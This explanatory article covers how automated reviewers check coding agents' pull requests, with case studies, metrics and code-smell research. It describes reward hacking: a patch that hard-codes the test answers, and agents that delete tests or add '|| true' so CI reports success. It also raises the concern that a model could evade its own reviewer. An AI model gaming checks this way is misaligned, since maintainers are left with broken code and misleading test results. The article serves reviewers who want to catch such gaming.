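# AI code review of agent-written code: code smells, gamed tests and how reviewers catch them

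## How an agent's change reaches the decision to merge

In AI code review, AI systems called automated reviewers read proposed changes to software and report problems before the changes become part of it. Programmers have reviewed one another's changes for decades, but coding agents now write a large share of changes. A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (a project's files and their history), edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Automated reviewers often read agents' changes before a person does.

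A pull request is a set of proposed changes that someone submits for review. If it is accepted, a maintainer merges it into the main copy of the code. Reviewers mostly work from the diff, the lines that the change adds and removes. Much of the evidence about agents' pull requests comes from GitHub, where many software projects keep their code.

Agent-written code can contain ordinary mistakes. It can also pass its tests but be badly built, or pass because the agent exploited the tests instead of doing the work.

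### One issue and three patches

Suppose a project has a function, `parse_duration`, that turns a written length of time into seconds. A user opens an issue (a written request for a fix or a new feature) asking that `parse_duration("1h30m")` return 5400. The project's tests check that "45s" gives 45, "2m" gives 120 and "1h30m" gives 5400. The repository already has a helper, `split_units`, that splits a string such as "1h30m" into its numbers and units.

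Patch A calls the helper, converts each part to seconds and adds up the results:

```python
SECONDS = {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}

def parse_duration(text):
    return sum(n * SECONDS[unit] for n, unit in split_units(text))
```

Patch B, which has the same table of seconds, is also correct. But the agent rewrote the helper's work from scratch and left in a branch that no other code uses:

```python
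def parse_duration(text, strict=False):
    if strict:                  # no caller sets this
        text = text.strip().lower()
    total, digits = 0, ""
    for ch in text:
        if ch.isdigit():
            digits += ch
        else:
            total += int(digits) * SECONDS[ch]
            digits = ""
    return total
```

Patch C looks up the three strings in the tests and returns the expected answers as constants:

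```python
def parse_duration(text):
    return {"45s": 45, "2m": 120, "1h30m": 5400}[text]
```

All three patches pass the visible tests, which the agent can read or run while it works. Held-out tests are kept from the agent until an evaluator scores its work. One held-out input, "2h5m", exposes patch C, which stops with an error, while A and B return 7500 (7200 seconds for the two hours plus 300 for the five minutes).

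Researchers who score or train agents often have held-out tests, but ordinary projects seldom do, because their tests sit in the same repository as the code and the agent can open them. So somebody usually has to find the fault in C by reading it or thinking of a new input.

### Smells, bugs and hacks

A code smell is a flaw in how working code is built that makes it harder to maintain. Patch B has two, the duplicated helper and the dead branch, and a user of the program would notice neither. But if a maintainer later extends `split_units` to accept days, `parse_duration` will keep rejecting them until somebody discovers the second copy.

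A bug is a fault in what the code does. For example, an honest attempt at the same issue might read only a single digit before the "h". It would pass the three visible tests and "2h5m", but fail on "12h". A change that passes the available tests but fails stronger ones is usually called a plausible but wrong patch, whether or not the agent gamed anything. Held-out tests can also miss such bugs, because they are only a further sample of inputs.

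Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success by means other than doing the intended task. The term comes from machine learning, where a reward is the number a model is trained to increase. In code review, the measure is usually a set of tests or other automatic checks. Patch C is a gamed patch, a change that passes its checks through reward hacking. A reviewer can call it that without knowing what the agent wanted, because the definition depends on how the code passed the checks.

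The three faults can overlap, and C has all of them. It games the tests, it gives no answer for any other duration, and its table of special cases would need a new line for every string a user might type. A hack can also occur without a bug in the new code, for example if an agent writes patch A, finds that an unrelated test fails, and deletes that test. Hacks and bugs are sometimes hard to tell apart from the diff alone, because code that handles only the formats in the tests may come from a narrow reading of the issue. The trajectory, which records the agent's commands, file reads, edits and messages, can help settle such cases.

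Andrea Griffiths of GitHub draws a similar distinction in the company's guide for human reviewers, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*. She warns of agents that weaken the automatic checks, agents that write a new utility where the project already has one, and code that "compiles, passes every test, and is wrong", such as code missing a permission check on a path that no test exercises. These problems need different remedies. More tests would catch C and might catch the single-digit bug, but no test of the function's output would catch B.

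### From the issue to the merge

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) reproduces a real case from start to finish. GitHub's Copilot agent received an issue, wrote a patch and submitted a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer commented, and the agent replied and changed the code in a further commit (a saved set of edits). Not every agent can answer comments this way. Between the issue and the merge, a change like this can pass through several checks, each with access to different information.

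The issue limits what anyone later in the process can compare the code with. The request about `parse_duration` gives one input and one output. It doesn't specify how to handle "2h5m", spaces, or invalid text. Patch C fulfils a literal reading of the request.

The agent has wider access to the written material than any other participant. It can open any file in the repository, run the visible tests and try again until they pass. But according to GitHub's guide, agents find a pattern in the codebase and replicate it, often without checking whether a suitable utility exists elsewhere, which is how a patch like B comes about. Agents also lack any knowledge that the team never wrote down.

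Some agents then check their own work. GitHub's coding agent has scanned its code with CodeQL since October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). CodeQL builds a model of a program and searches it for patterns of known vulnerabilities. The agent also checks new dependencies against a database of security advisories, looks for exposed passwords and keys, and reviews its changes for quality. If a check flags a problem, the agent tries to fix it and reports it in the pull request summary. A, B and C contain no problems for the security scans to find. The quality review could catch the duplication in B if it reads the file with the helper.

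Reviewers mainly receive the diff and a description that the agent wrote. These descriptions generally match the diffs. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) measured how closely descriptions matched diffs in meaning and found that agents' pull requests scored about the same as people's or slightly higher (a mean of 0.94 against 0.93 on one of their measures, where 1 is a perfect match). They point out that this does not measure code quality. For example, a description of patch C that read "adds support for 1h30m" would match its diff very well.

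Continuous integration, or CI, is the set of tests and other checks that run automatically on every proposed change. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* gives typical examples: a search for leftover "to-do" notes, linting (which enforces a consistent layout and style) and tests of whether the new code works without breaking existing functions. CI's great advantage over a reader is that it executes the code. But it can only run the checks that somebody has written, and A, B and C all pass the three visible tests.

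A change can also alter the CI checks it has to pass, because CI settings are usually stored in the repository. Agents whose changes fail CI sometimes remove tests, skip the lint step or add `|| true` to the test command, which makes it report success even when the tests fail. In its guide, GitHub therefore tells reviewers to look at changes to tests and CI settings before reading any application code, and to block any change that weakens them.

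The automated reviewer comes next, and what it can catch depends on what it can read. A reviewer that receives only the diff cannot tell that B duplicates a helper in another file. Copilot's reviewer can explore the repository and read linked issues and pull requests, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, so it can compare B with the helper and C with the request. Reading beyond the diff can also prevent mistaken complaints. In an example from Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), one AI reviewer warned of a possible crash if an app couldn't find a product. Code in another file already dealt with that situation, so Copilot had reason to drop the warning.

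An automated reviewer's report consists of findings, each describing one problem and usually tied to a file and line. A finding may be wrong, and the absence of findings is weak evidence that the code is correct. GitHub reports that its reviewer makes no comments in 29% of reviews. The company recommends using the tool as a first pass before human review, to catch problems such as style inconsistencies, obvious logic errors and missing error handling.

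A human reviewer can bring knowledge that isn't in any file, such as past outages, odd cases the team has learned about the hard way, and practical limits on how the system runs. Someone who remembers that customers type these durations by hand would think of "2h5m" at once. But reviewers have little time for this, and they usually work alone. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology, who sorted 25,264 agents' pull requests from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer did both the reviewing and the fixing. Patch C is easy to spot when it is two lines long, but in a diff of several hundred lines, the same trick could sit in a table that looks like configuration.

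A project can set up merge gates, which are checks a change must pass before it can be merged, and can also require a person's approval. A merge therefore shows that the change passed the gates and that somebody with the authority to accept it did so, but it is poor evidence that the code is correct. Raida and Hou found almost the same merge rate with one human participant (81.2%) as with several (80.3%), but their data do not include the later reversals and repairs that would indicate how good the merged code was.

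### The volume of agent-written and AI-reviewed changes

The largest counts come from GitHub's data on its own platform. More than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), citing GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). These agent-started pull requests numbered 110 million, about six times as many as in March. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese article on the same report, gives the merge rates. In September, projects merged 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of those with no detected agent involvement. In February, the rate for agent-started pull requests was 83%, lower than for the others.

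GitHub says Copilot has done more than 60 million code reviews, that its use for review has grown tenfold since launch, and that it accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. More than 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every pull request. In its later October report, GitHub put the growth in use of AI-assisted review at over 90% in a year. Since August 2026, Copilot can also automatically review pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). The review figures above don't measure how often AI both writes and reviews the same change.

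Outsiders cannot easily check these totals because agents' work is not always labeled. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* counts only pull requests opened by bot accounts, and says the real number is higher because many developers submit agent-written code under their own names.

Li and colleagues built AIDev, the main public dataset for research on agent-written pull requests. It holds 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 116,211 repositories. A subset of 33,596 pull requests, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars, includes the review comments, commits and related issues. Many findings about agent-written code are based on this dataset and share its limits.

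The most obvious limit of the AIDev data is its age. Collection ended on 1 August 2025, and both the agents and the way people use them have changed a good deal since. Ogenrwot and Businge used the data to show that people's pull requests touched more files than agents' did. GitHub's figures for 2026, as reported by @IT, show the opposite, with about 87% of agent-started pull requests changing several files, compared with 79% of the rest. The two comparisons use different projects and measures, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but the older result is an unreliable guide to current pull requests.

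It is also hard to tell which code agents wrote. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), which extended the AIDev data for popular Python projects to November 2025, identified agents by the traces they leave: a branch name that begins with "codex/", Devin's bot account, or a line that credits Claude as co-author. Agent-written code without such a trace would be counted as human, making any difference between the two groups harder to detect. AIDev's human group is also small, at 6,618 pull requests, and some records lack the text of the patch. All the data comes from public repositories, so the findings may not apply to private company code, which is reviewed differently.

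The average merge rate across agents can also mislead, because it depends on how many pull requests each agent submitted. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted 9,428 pull requests from agents, of which projects merged 7,293, or 77%. Codex submitted nearly two thirds of the 9,428 and had a merge rate of 90%, while Devin's was 38%.

The same study looked for commits that introduced bugs in 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people. The agents' rate was comparable or lower, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. By contrast, a study by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, found that AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical problems in running systems as engineers' peer-reviewed code, according to a summary by Help Net Security. The human code in that comparison had been peer-reviewed, but Help Net Security does not say how much review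 the AI-generated code had received. The comparison by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues is fairer because both sets of changes had been merged, though it leaves out the 2,135 agents' pull requests that projects rejected.

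## How an automated reviewer works

Software teams used programs to check changes well before language models could read code. Google, for example, connected FindBugs to its review process, which led to fixes for more than 1,000 issues, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). FindBugs is a static analysis tool, which searches code for known patterns of error without running it. Such tools could flag a possible crash but couldn't suggest a simpler design.

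A reviewer built on a language model can comment on design, naming, or whether a change meets the requirements in the issue. It can also describe problems that don't exist. Its makers therefore have to give the model enough context to judge a change and decide which of its comments to show. They usually measure the result by precision (the share of findings that are correct) and recall (the share of real problems that the reviewer finds).

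### What the reviewer receives

A review usually begins when someone opens a pull request or adds commits to one. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* gives a complete recipe for teams that want to run their own reviewer on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A script in the project's CI assembles a prompt from the repository's name, a list of changed files and the diff, with five unchanged lines around each change. The prompt opens with instructions to flag only problems that the change introduces and the author can act on, to cite exact lines, and to leave out trivial remarks. The script also gives the model read-only access to the repository, so it can open other files. But the prompt includes neither the pull request's description nor the issue. A reviewer set up this way would receive patch C, the table of three expected answers, without the request behind it.

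Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira and the code host Bitbucket, gives its reviewer more context. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that contains the diff, the pull request's title and description, and the Jira issue, which typically states the reason for the change and the conditions it has to meet. Atlassian's engineers also wrote guidelines on what to look for in code and in test files, and on how to word a comment.

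Other makers let each team write its own guidelines in a rules file, a text file in the repository that the reviewer reads. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that teams can steer OpenAI's reviewer through AGENTS.md, which can cover a whole repository or a single package within it. Bugbot, the reviewer from the code editor company Cursor, uses BUGBOT.md and also reads existing comments on the pull request, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Bugbot* (2026), a copy of Cursor's documentation.

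The reviewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads instructions from a file called REVIEW.md. Anthropic advises a team's technical lead to use this file to specify what to check (bugs, security, and whether the change follows the specification), what to skip, and which findings count as "Important" or only as a "Nit". Claude Code's agents also read a general project file, CLAUDE.md, for every task. According to Augment Code, which sells a competing product, the reviewer treats a new violation of CLAUDE.md as a Nit, but REVIEW.md goes directly to the agents that find and verify problems and can raise a rule to Important.

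For `parse_duration`, a line in the rules file such as "use the existing helpers for parsing text" would give a reviewer reason to look for the helper that patch B duplicates. A pull request can also change the rules file, so human reviewers should review edits to it as carefully as edits to CI settings.

### Reading the diff or the whole repository

The quickest reviewers read only the diff and perhaps some code around it. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a careful version from ByteDance. This reviewer splits the diff into pieces and extends each piece to include the complete function around it, up to about four times the original size. It then marks every line as added, deleted or unchanged. Even so, it would miss the duplication in patch B, because the original helper is in another file.

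Missing context also causes false alarms. One Atlassian engineer complained about a RovoDev comment, "AI seems to think this is PHP code, it's Javascript". Tantithamthavorn and colleagues attribute such errors to prompts that leave out details such as the programming language, library versions and surrounding code.

A reviewer with access to the repository works more like a coding agent. The model reads the diff, then chooses what to search for or which file to open next until it has enough information. With patch B, it could search for other code that splits durations and find the helper. With patch C, it could open the test file, notice that the three strings in the table are the three test inputs, and run `parse_duration("2h5m")`, which would produce an error and confirm the fault. A reviewer that can read the repository but can't run code could only suspect the fault.

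OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) reports a test of this kind of reviewer on real failures. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and had Codex review them. It then asked the engineers who had handled each incident whether Codex's comments would have made a difference. They said yes in more than 10 cases, about 22% of the incidents examined. Human reviewers had approved all of those changes. Among other things, Codex pointed out effects on modules that the diff did not touch. But this is a vendor's case study, and the engineers already knew how each incident had turned out. The test also included only harmful changes, so it doesn't measure how often Codex would flag harmless ones.

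More context can make a review worse if it's irrelevant. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated reviewers, identifies irrelevant code retrieved by the reviewer as a significant cause of incorrect comments. In a talk with the same title as OpenAI's paper, Trębacz points out that useful context is often missing too, so the reviewer has to guess at the developer's intentions and the full environment in which the code will run.

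### From candidate findings to posted comments

The model first produces a set of candidate findings. In OpenAI's recipe, each finding has a short title, an explanation, a file and line range, a priority from 0 to 3, and the model's confidence from 0 to 1. The model also gives an overall verdict, "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect". The script posts every finding as a comment beside the relevant lines and adds a summary. It prints the confidence score but does not filter findings by it, so which findings are posted depends entirely on the model and its instructions.

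Most commercial reviewers filter the model's findings before developers see them. *Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the process Cursor used when it launched Bugbot in July 2025. Bugbot ran eight parallel passes over the same diff, each with the parts of the diff in a different order, which nudged the model toward different lines of reasoning. It grouped similar findings, dropped any that only one pass had reported, and merged each remaining group into a single description. It then removed unwanted categories, such as compiler warnings, and had another model check for false alarms. Finally, it removed any findings it had posted in an earlier run.

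The vote works on the assumption that a real bug, unlike a chance misreading, will turn up again when the model reads the diff in another order. It does little to filter out a mistake that the model makes every time, and it discards a real bug that only one of the eight passes found.

### OpenAI's reviewer and its forerunner

OpenAI's work on code review began with CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) presented in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. CriticGPT read a programming question and a model's answer, and wrote a critique of the answer. To train it, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. A second model learned to predict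 their rankings, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Longer critiques covered more of the real problems but were also more likely to contain trivial complaints and imaginary bugs. To manage this trade-off, the team generated many critiques for each answer and scored them, adding a bonus for every passage a critique commented on. A larger bonus favoured thorough critiques over cautious ones.

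*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains and tests reviewers with checklists of points that a good review should cover. Longer reviews tend to cover more of the list, so *Sphinx* reduces the reward for reviews that run far over the expected length. Its benchmark of 2,500 pull requests includes 250 clean ones, for which the only right answer is "No comment".

CriticGPT had no access to a repository, and Trębacz and colleagues write that it wasn't suitable for use in practice. The reviewer they described in December 2025 is part of the Codex models (gpt-5-codex and gpt-5.1-codex-max), can search the whole repository and can execute code. They trained it to favour precision over recall, accepting what they call "modestly reduced recall". They did this because developers bypass a check that is slow or noisy. Instructions can shift the balance, from reporting only the most critical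 and certain problems to reporting as many as possible.

OpenAI had experienced engineers judge AI review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects to see what repository access and training added. GPT-5 with only the diff found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for review, was less likely to make incorrect or unimportant comments. It had also received Codex's general training in programming, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the review training.

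The engineers' judgments are also uncertain, because they were assessing code they didn't maintain. Trębacz says that several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found only after an hour's work that Codex was right. Some of the comments marked "incorrect" in such an evaluation may therefore be correct.

OpenAI turned to deployment for better evidence. The reviewer checks every pull request in the company's internal repositories, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external ones a day. OpenAI reports that developers change their code after 52.7% of its comments, and that over 80% of the reactions to comments are positive. The other 47.3% of comments could be wrong, too minor to act on, or set aside for later. A change also doesn't prove that the comment was right, especially since Codex often helps make the change and accepting a suggestion takes little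 effort. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged pull requests now need follow-up bug fixes, but they don't say how many fewer.

The percentage of comments that lead to changes doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI measured recall on problems people had already confirmed, which leaves out any that both people and the reviewer overlooked. Trębacz warns that some developers have started to rely on the reviewer and could take its thumbs-up as proof that code is safe to deploy. The same model also writes code, which raises the question of whether it could learn to get around its own review.

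### When a comment is worth posting

Trębacz and colleagues express their preference for precision as a rule. A comment should go to the developer if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

```text
value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved
                     − cost of human checking
                     − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is wrong. OpenAI gives no numbers for the other terms, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that it has found a bug. Fixing the bug now would save 60 minutes later, checking the comment takes a developer 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The expected saving is 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 41 minutes, so the comment is worth posting.

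Now take a style comment that is 90% likely to be right but would save only 2 minutes. Checking it takes 3 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10, as before. The comment's value is 0.9 × 2 − 3 − 0.1 × 10 = −2.2 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out, even though it is more likely to be right than the bug warning.

The rule also suppresses warnings about some real bugs. If the reviewer were only 20% sure of the 60-minute bug, the warning's value would be 0.2 × 60 − 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −1 minute. Dropping a hundred such warnings would save developers 100 minutes overall, but about 20 real bugs would go unreported. Unless the author asks for a fuller report, they can't tell whether the reviewer dropped a doubtful warning or found nothing.

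Under this rule, a doubtful warning is still worth flagging if the bug would take up enough time. For a bug that would take up 600 minutes, the same 20% chance gives a value of +107. *AACR-Bench* reproduces a reviewer prompt with a stricter rule: "If you are not certain an issue is real, do not flag it." A reviewer following that line would drop even the 600-minute warning.

The value of reporting a code smell is hard to estimate this way. Reporting the duplicated helper in patch B may save hours if somebody later changes `split_units`, but saves no time if nobody does. The reviewer has to guess whether anyone will, and if it considers only the next few weeks, it will usually decide not to report the smell. The harm from a false alarm also varies. At ByteDance, Sun and colleagues found that developers who received numerous comments tended to ignore all of them, and that inaccurate comments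 early on badly damaged trust. The tenth false alarm may therefore do much more harm than the first, because it can lead a developer to ignore the correct comment that follows.

### How other reviewers differ

In the autumn of 2025, Cursor replaced Bugbot's eight fixed passes with a single agent that decides for itself where to look and which tools to call. Kaplan says this brought the largest gains of any change. The old version had needed instructions to hold it back, but the agent was too cautious, so Cursor told it to investigate every suspicious pattern and lean toward reporting. In January 2026, Cursor was still planning to have Bugbot run code to confirm its own findings. It has since released Autofix, in which separate agents test the software on their own virtual machines and propose fixes. Cursor says developers merge over 35% of the proposed fixes.

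Claude Code instead runs several agents at once, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*. Each reads the diff and surrounding code for a different class of problem. Agents with different tasks can't confirm one another's findings by vote, so a further step checks each candidate finding against how the code actually behaves. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the findings by severity and posts them beside the code. A review takes 20 minutes on average, and longer for large or complex changes. The product was still a research preview in August 2026, open to Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers.

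Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 54% of the company's own pull requests now receive substantive comments, up from 16% before it introduced the reviewer. These figures don't show how many of the comments are correct. The reviewer never approves a pull request, and its findings don't block one unless a team sets up a merge gate that uses them.

RovoDev and BitsAI-CR both follow a fixed sequence in which one model writes comments and others filter them. RovoDev uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write comments, without training it on customers' code. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's output) then discards comments that don't fit the change, and a smaller model removes vague ones such as "Needs improvement". Atlassian has since developed a "comment ranker" to replace several of its hand-written filters.

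ByteDance instead trained its own models on 219 review rules for five programming languages. One model looks for violations of the rules, and a second accepts or rejects each comment, because the first invents problems. In one case, the first model recommended removing the underscore from `basicInfoInstantHome`, which has none. In a test on 1,397 pieces of code, adding the second model raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% and lowered recall from 45.5% to 39.8%. Sun and colleagues also tried a version that reasoned before answering, which kept more of the correct comments but took 31 seconds per comment instead of 1.7. They chose the faster version, which was also more precise.

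GitHub's Copilot reviewer also explores the repository and can use several AI reviewers on one change, but it often reports nothing. Bugbot probably reports nothing on many runs too, since it averaged only 0.7 reported bugs per run in January 2026, up from 0.4 at launch.

### What the makers' figures measure

Makers of automated reviewers like to report how often developers act on the reviewer's comments, because they can count this automatically. Each company defines the measure differently, and all the figures below are self-reported.

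| Reviewer | What counts as acting on a comment | Share of comments | Human reviewers' comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | The author addresses it with a code change | 52.7% | Not reported |
| RovoDev | The author changes the lines and resolves the problem in the next commit | 38.7% | 44.45% |
| BitsAI-CR (Go code only) | Any of the flagged lines changes in a later commit | 26.7% | 35–46% |
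| Bugbot | An LLM judge finds the problem fixed by the time of the merge | 78.1% | Not reported |

The Bugbot figure comes from *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, in which Zhao applied Cursor's measure to several products on public repositories. CodeRabbit, another commercial reviewer, scored 49.0%, Copilot 46.7% and Codex 45.1%. Bugbot's lead over products with other aims is unsurprising, because Cursor had spent months improving it on this measure.

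Zhao also treats every comment that developers left unresolved as a false alarm, but ByteDance's data suggest that developers leave some correct comments unresolved too. The share of BitsAI-CR's comments that people judged correct in a sample peaked at 75%, yet developers changed the flagged lines after only about a quarter of its comments on Go code. In a survey of 137 users, slightly more complained of correct but unnecessary comments (12.4%) than of incorrect ones (10.9%).

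Claims about speed also conflict. Atlassian's pull requests with RovoDev comments took a median of 14.35 hours to complete, compared with 20.73 hours for those without, and averaged 2.87 human comments instead of 4.45. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but completion times and human comments also fell across the company's repositories after it introduced RovoDev widely. One Atlassian team claims a 45% cut in completion time. By contrast, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an industry study of an earlier automated reviewer, found that the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Shorter reviews with fewer human comments could mean that the automated reviewer has taken over routine work, or that people are looking less carefully.

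Several companies now use developers' responses to decide what their automated reviewers report. RovoDev's filter for vague comments was trained on more than 50,000 past comments, each labelled by whether developers had resolved it. Bugbot turns reactions, replies and human reviewers' comments into new rules, and disables rules that keep drawing complaints. ByteDance considers removing rules whose findings are correct but ignored. For example, its reviewer, BitsAI-CR, flagged an unexplained 100 in Go code. Go's coding standards discourage such numbers, but the programmer marked the comment as unhelpful.

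This feedback spares developers unwanted comments, but it can also remove correct warnings about maintainability, which are easy to put off. Developers changed the flagged lines after 27.6% of BitsAI-CR's comments about null pointer exceptions (crashes that occur when code tries to use a missing value), compared with 17.9% of its comments about duplicated code.

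## Code smells in agent-written code and how they are caught

Researchers find several code smells in agents' work, including duplicated code, which ByteDance's developers often left in place after a reviewer had pointed it out. People write all of these smells too, so a count of smells in agents' code is hard to interpret without a comparison to human code, which many of the studies lack.

### The main smells

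In patch B, the agent wrote its own loop to split a duration, although `split_units` already did that. Researchers use the term "clones" for two pieces of code that do the same work. A Type-1 clone is an exact copy, a Type-2 clone is a copy with some names changed, and a Type-4 clone does the same work with different code. B's loop would be a Type-4 clone if `split_units` used a search pattern instead of a loop.

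Dead code is code that never runs or has no effect. B's `strict` branch is an example, since no caller sets `strict`. Several studies have found milder forms in agents' code, such as unused variables and arguments. *The AI-Generated Code Maintenance Trap* (tianpan.co, 2026), a practitioner's account, describes a larger form, in which an agent writes helper functions or whole classes that turn out to be unnecessary and nobody feels responsible for deleting them. The largest studies count unused variables, arguments and imports, but not abandoned helpers.

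A fallback is code that takes over when something unexpected happens. An agent can add one that nobody asked for, as in this variant of patch A:

```python
def parse_duration(text):
    return sum(n * SECONDS.get(unit, 1) for n, unit in split_units(text))
```

The fallback treats any unit missing from the table as seconds. If a maintainer later extends `split_units` to accept days but doesn't update the table, `parse_duration("2d")` will return 2 instead of stopping with an error. Static analysers can't distinguish a needless fallback from a useful one, so studies that rely on them have no figures for this smell.

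Over-broad exception handling hides mistakes in a similar way. An exception is an error signal that stops the program unless some code handles it, and code that handles every exception alike also hides the ones nobody expected. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, give an example that Claude Code added to ArchiveBox, a program for archiving web pages:

```python
try:
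    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

If the file is missing or damaged, the program continues without the data and reports no error. The project fixed this within hours in response to review comments from cubic, an automated reviewer, according to the commit title. Liu and colleagues found 41,374 cases of broad exception handling, making it the most common problem they found.

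Over-complex functions have too many paths for a reader to follow. The usual measure, cyclomatic complexity, is one plus the number of points where the code can branch or loop. An agent could have handled durations case by case:

```python
if "h" in text:
    if "m" in text:
        ...  # hours and minutes
    else:
        ...  # hours only
elif "m" in text:
    ...      # minutes only
```

SonarQube, a widely used static analyser, measures how complex a function is, giving extra weight to nested branches. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube on agents' bug fixes. Functions that were too complex by this measure were the second most common smell, after repeated pieces of text.

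Architectural smells concern how the parts of a program fit together, so they rarely show up in a single function. A god class takes on work that should be spread over many classes. Functionality is scattered if, for example, `parser.py`, `reports.py` and `billing.py` each contain some of the rules for durations. In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) found both problems in applications written by MetaGPT, a system of cooperating AI agents. They call the scattering a "modular mirage" because the agents had divided each program into files without keeping related behaviour together.

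Tests have smells of their own. A test may check several unrelated behaviours at once, or contain a group of assertions (statements that must be true for the test to pass) with nothing to show which one failed. Excessive mocking is another. A mock is a stand-in that replaces part of the program during a test and returns a fixed answer:

```python
def test_parse_duration():
    with patch("durations.split_units", return_value=[(1, "h"), (30, "m")]):
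        assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 5400
```

With patch A, this test checks the arithmetic but never runs the real `split_units`, so it would pass even if that helper were broken. Mocks are useful for replacing slow or unreliable parts, such as a payment service. A tool can count mocks, but deciding how many is too many takes judgement, so over-mocking is harder to measure than unused variables.

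### How researchers count smells

Most studies of code smells in agent-written code run a static analyser before and after a change and compare the warnings. Adding a line changes the line number of every later warning, so Liu and colleagues matched warnings that had the same rule and message and were on nearby lines. They counted an unmatched warning in the later version as new if it was on a line that the commit had changed, and an unmatched warning in the earlier version as fixed.

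Large changes naturally produce more warnings than small ones. Cynthia and colleagues therefore also calculated a density:

```text
issue density = 1,000 × new issues / (lines added + lines deleted)
```

Smell density, the number of smells per thousand lines, makes changes of different sizes comparable, but it can make long-winded code look better than it is. Suppose one agent completes a task in 100 lines with 2 smells, and another takes 200 lines with 4. Both have a density of 20, but the longer solution leaves maintainers with twice as many smells and twice as much code.

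Warnings of this kind also miss most Type-4 clones, which have little text in common with the original. For these, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, used a model that turns each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. Functions with similar purposes should have similar embeddings. The researchers compared every new function in a pull request with every function already in the project and kept the highest similarity:

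```text
redundancy score = the highest similarity(f, g), where
                   f is any new function in the pull request
                   g is any function already in the project
```

Huang and colleagues set a pull request's redundancy score to the highest closest-match score among the functions it adds, because a single bad duplicate can cause trouble later. If three new functions score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the pull request scores 0.9. The researchers excluded functions that the change had only moved or renamed, which would otherwise look like perfect copies.

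Architecture metrics measure dependencies between classes and modules. Zhu and colleagues used PyExamine, which reports smells at the function, class and system levels. These metrics don't always match a maintainer's judgement. For example, only patch A depends on `split_units`, so a metric that penalises dependencies would score patch B slightly better.

### Smells that agents add and remove

Liu and colleagues examined 302,579 commits by Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin in 6,299 public repositories. They found 484,366 new issues, 89.3% of which were code smells. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issue, and those averaged about 18 issues each, so a small share of commits needs most of the reviewers' attention.

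The same commits removed slightly more smells (439,817) than they added (432,748). The method may favour the agents a little, because it counted any old smell that disappeared as fixed, even if the commit had just deleted the code around it. Still, the figures suggest that agents clean up code as well as making it messier. They did worse on more serious problems, adding more correctness issues than they fixed and about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed. In one function in Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web data, Devin passed on a variable called `cache` that didn't exist. Any call to the function would have failed, and a maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

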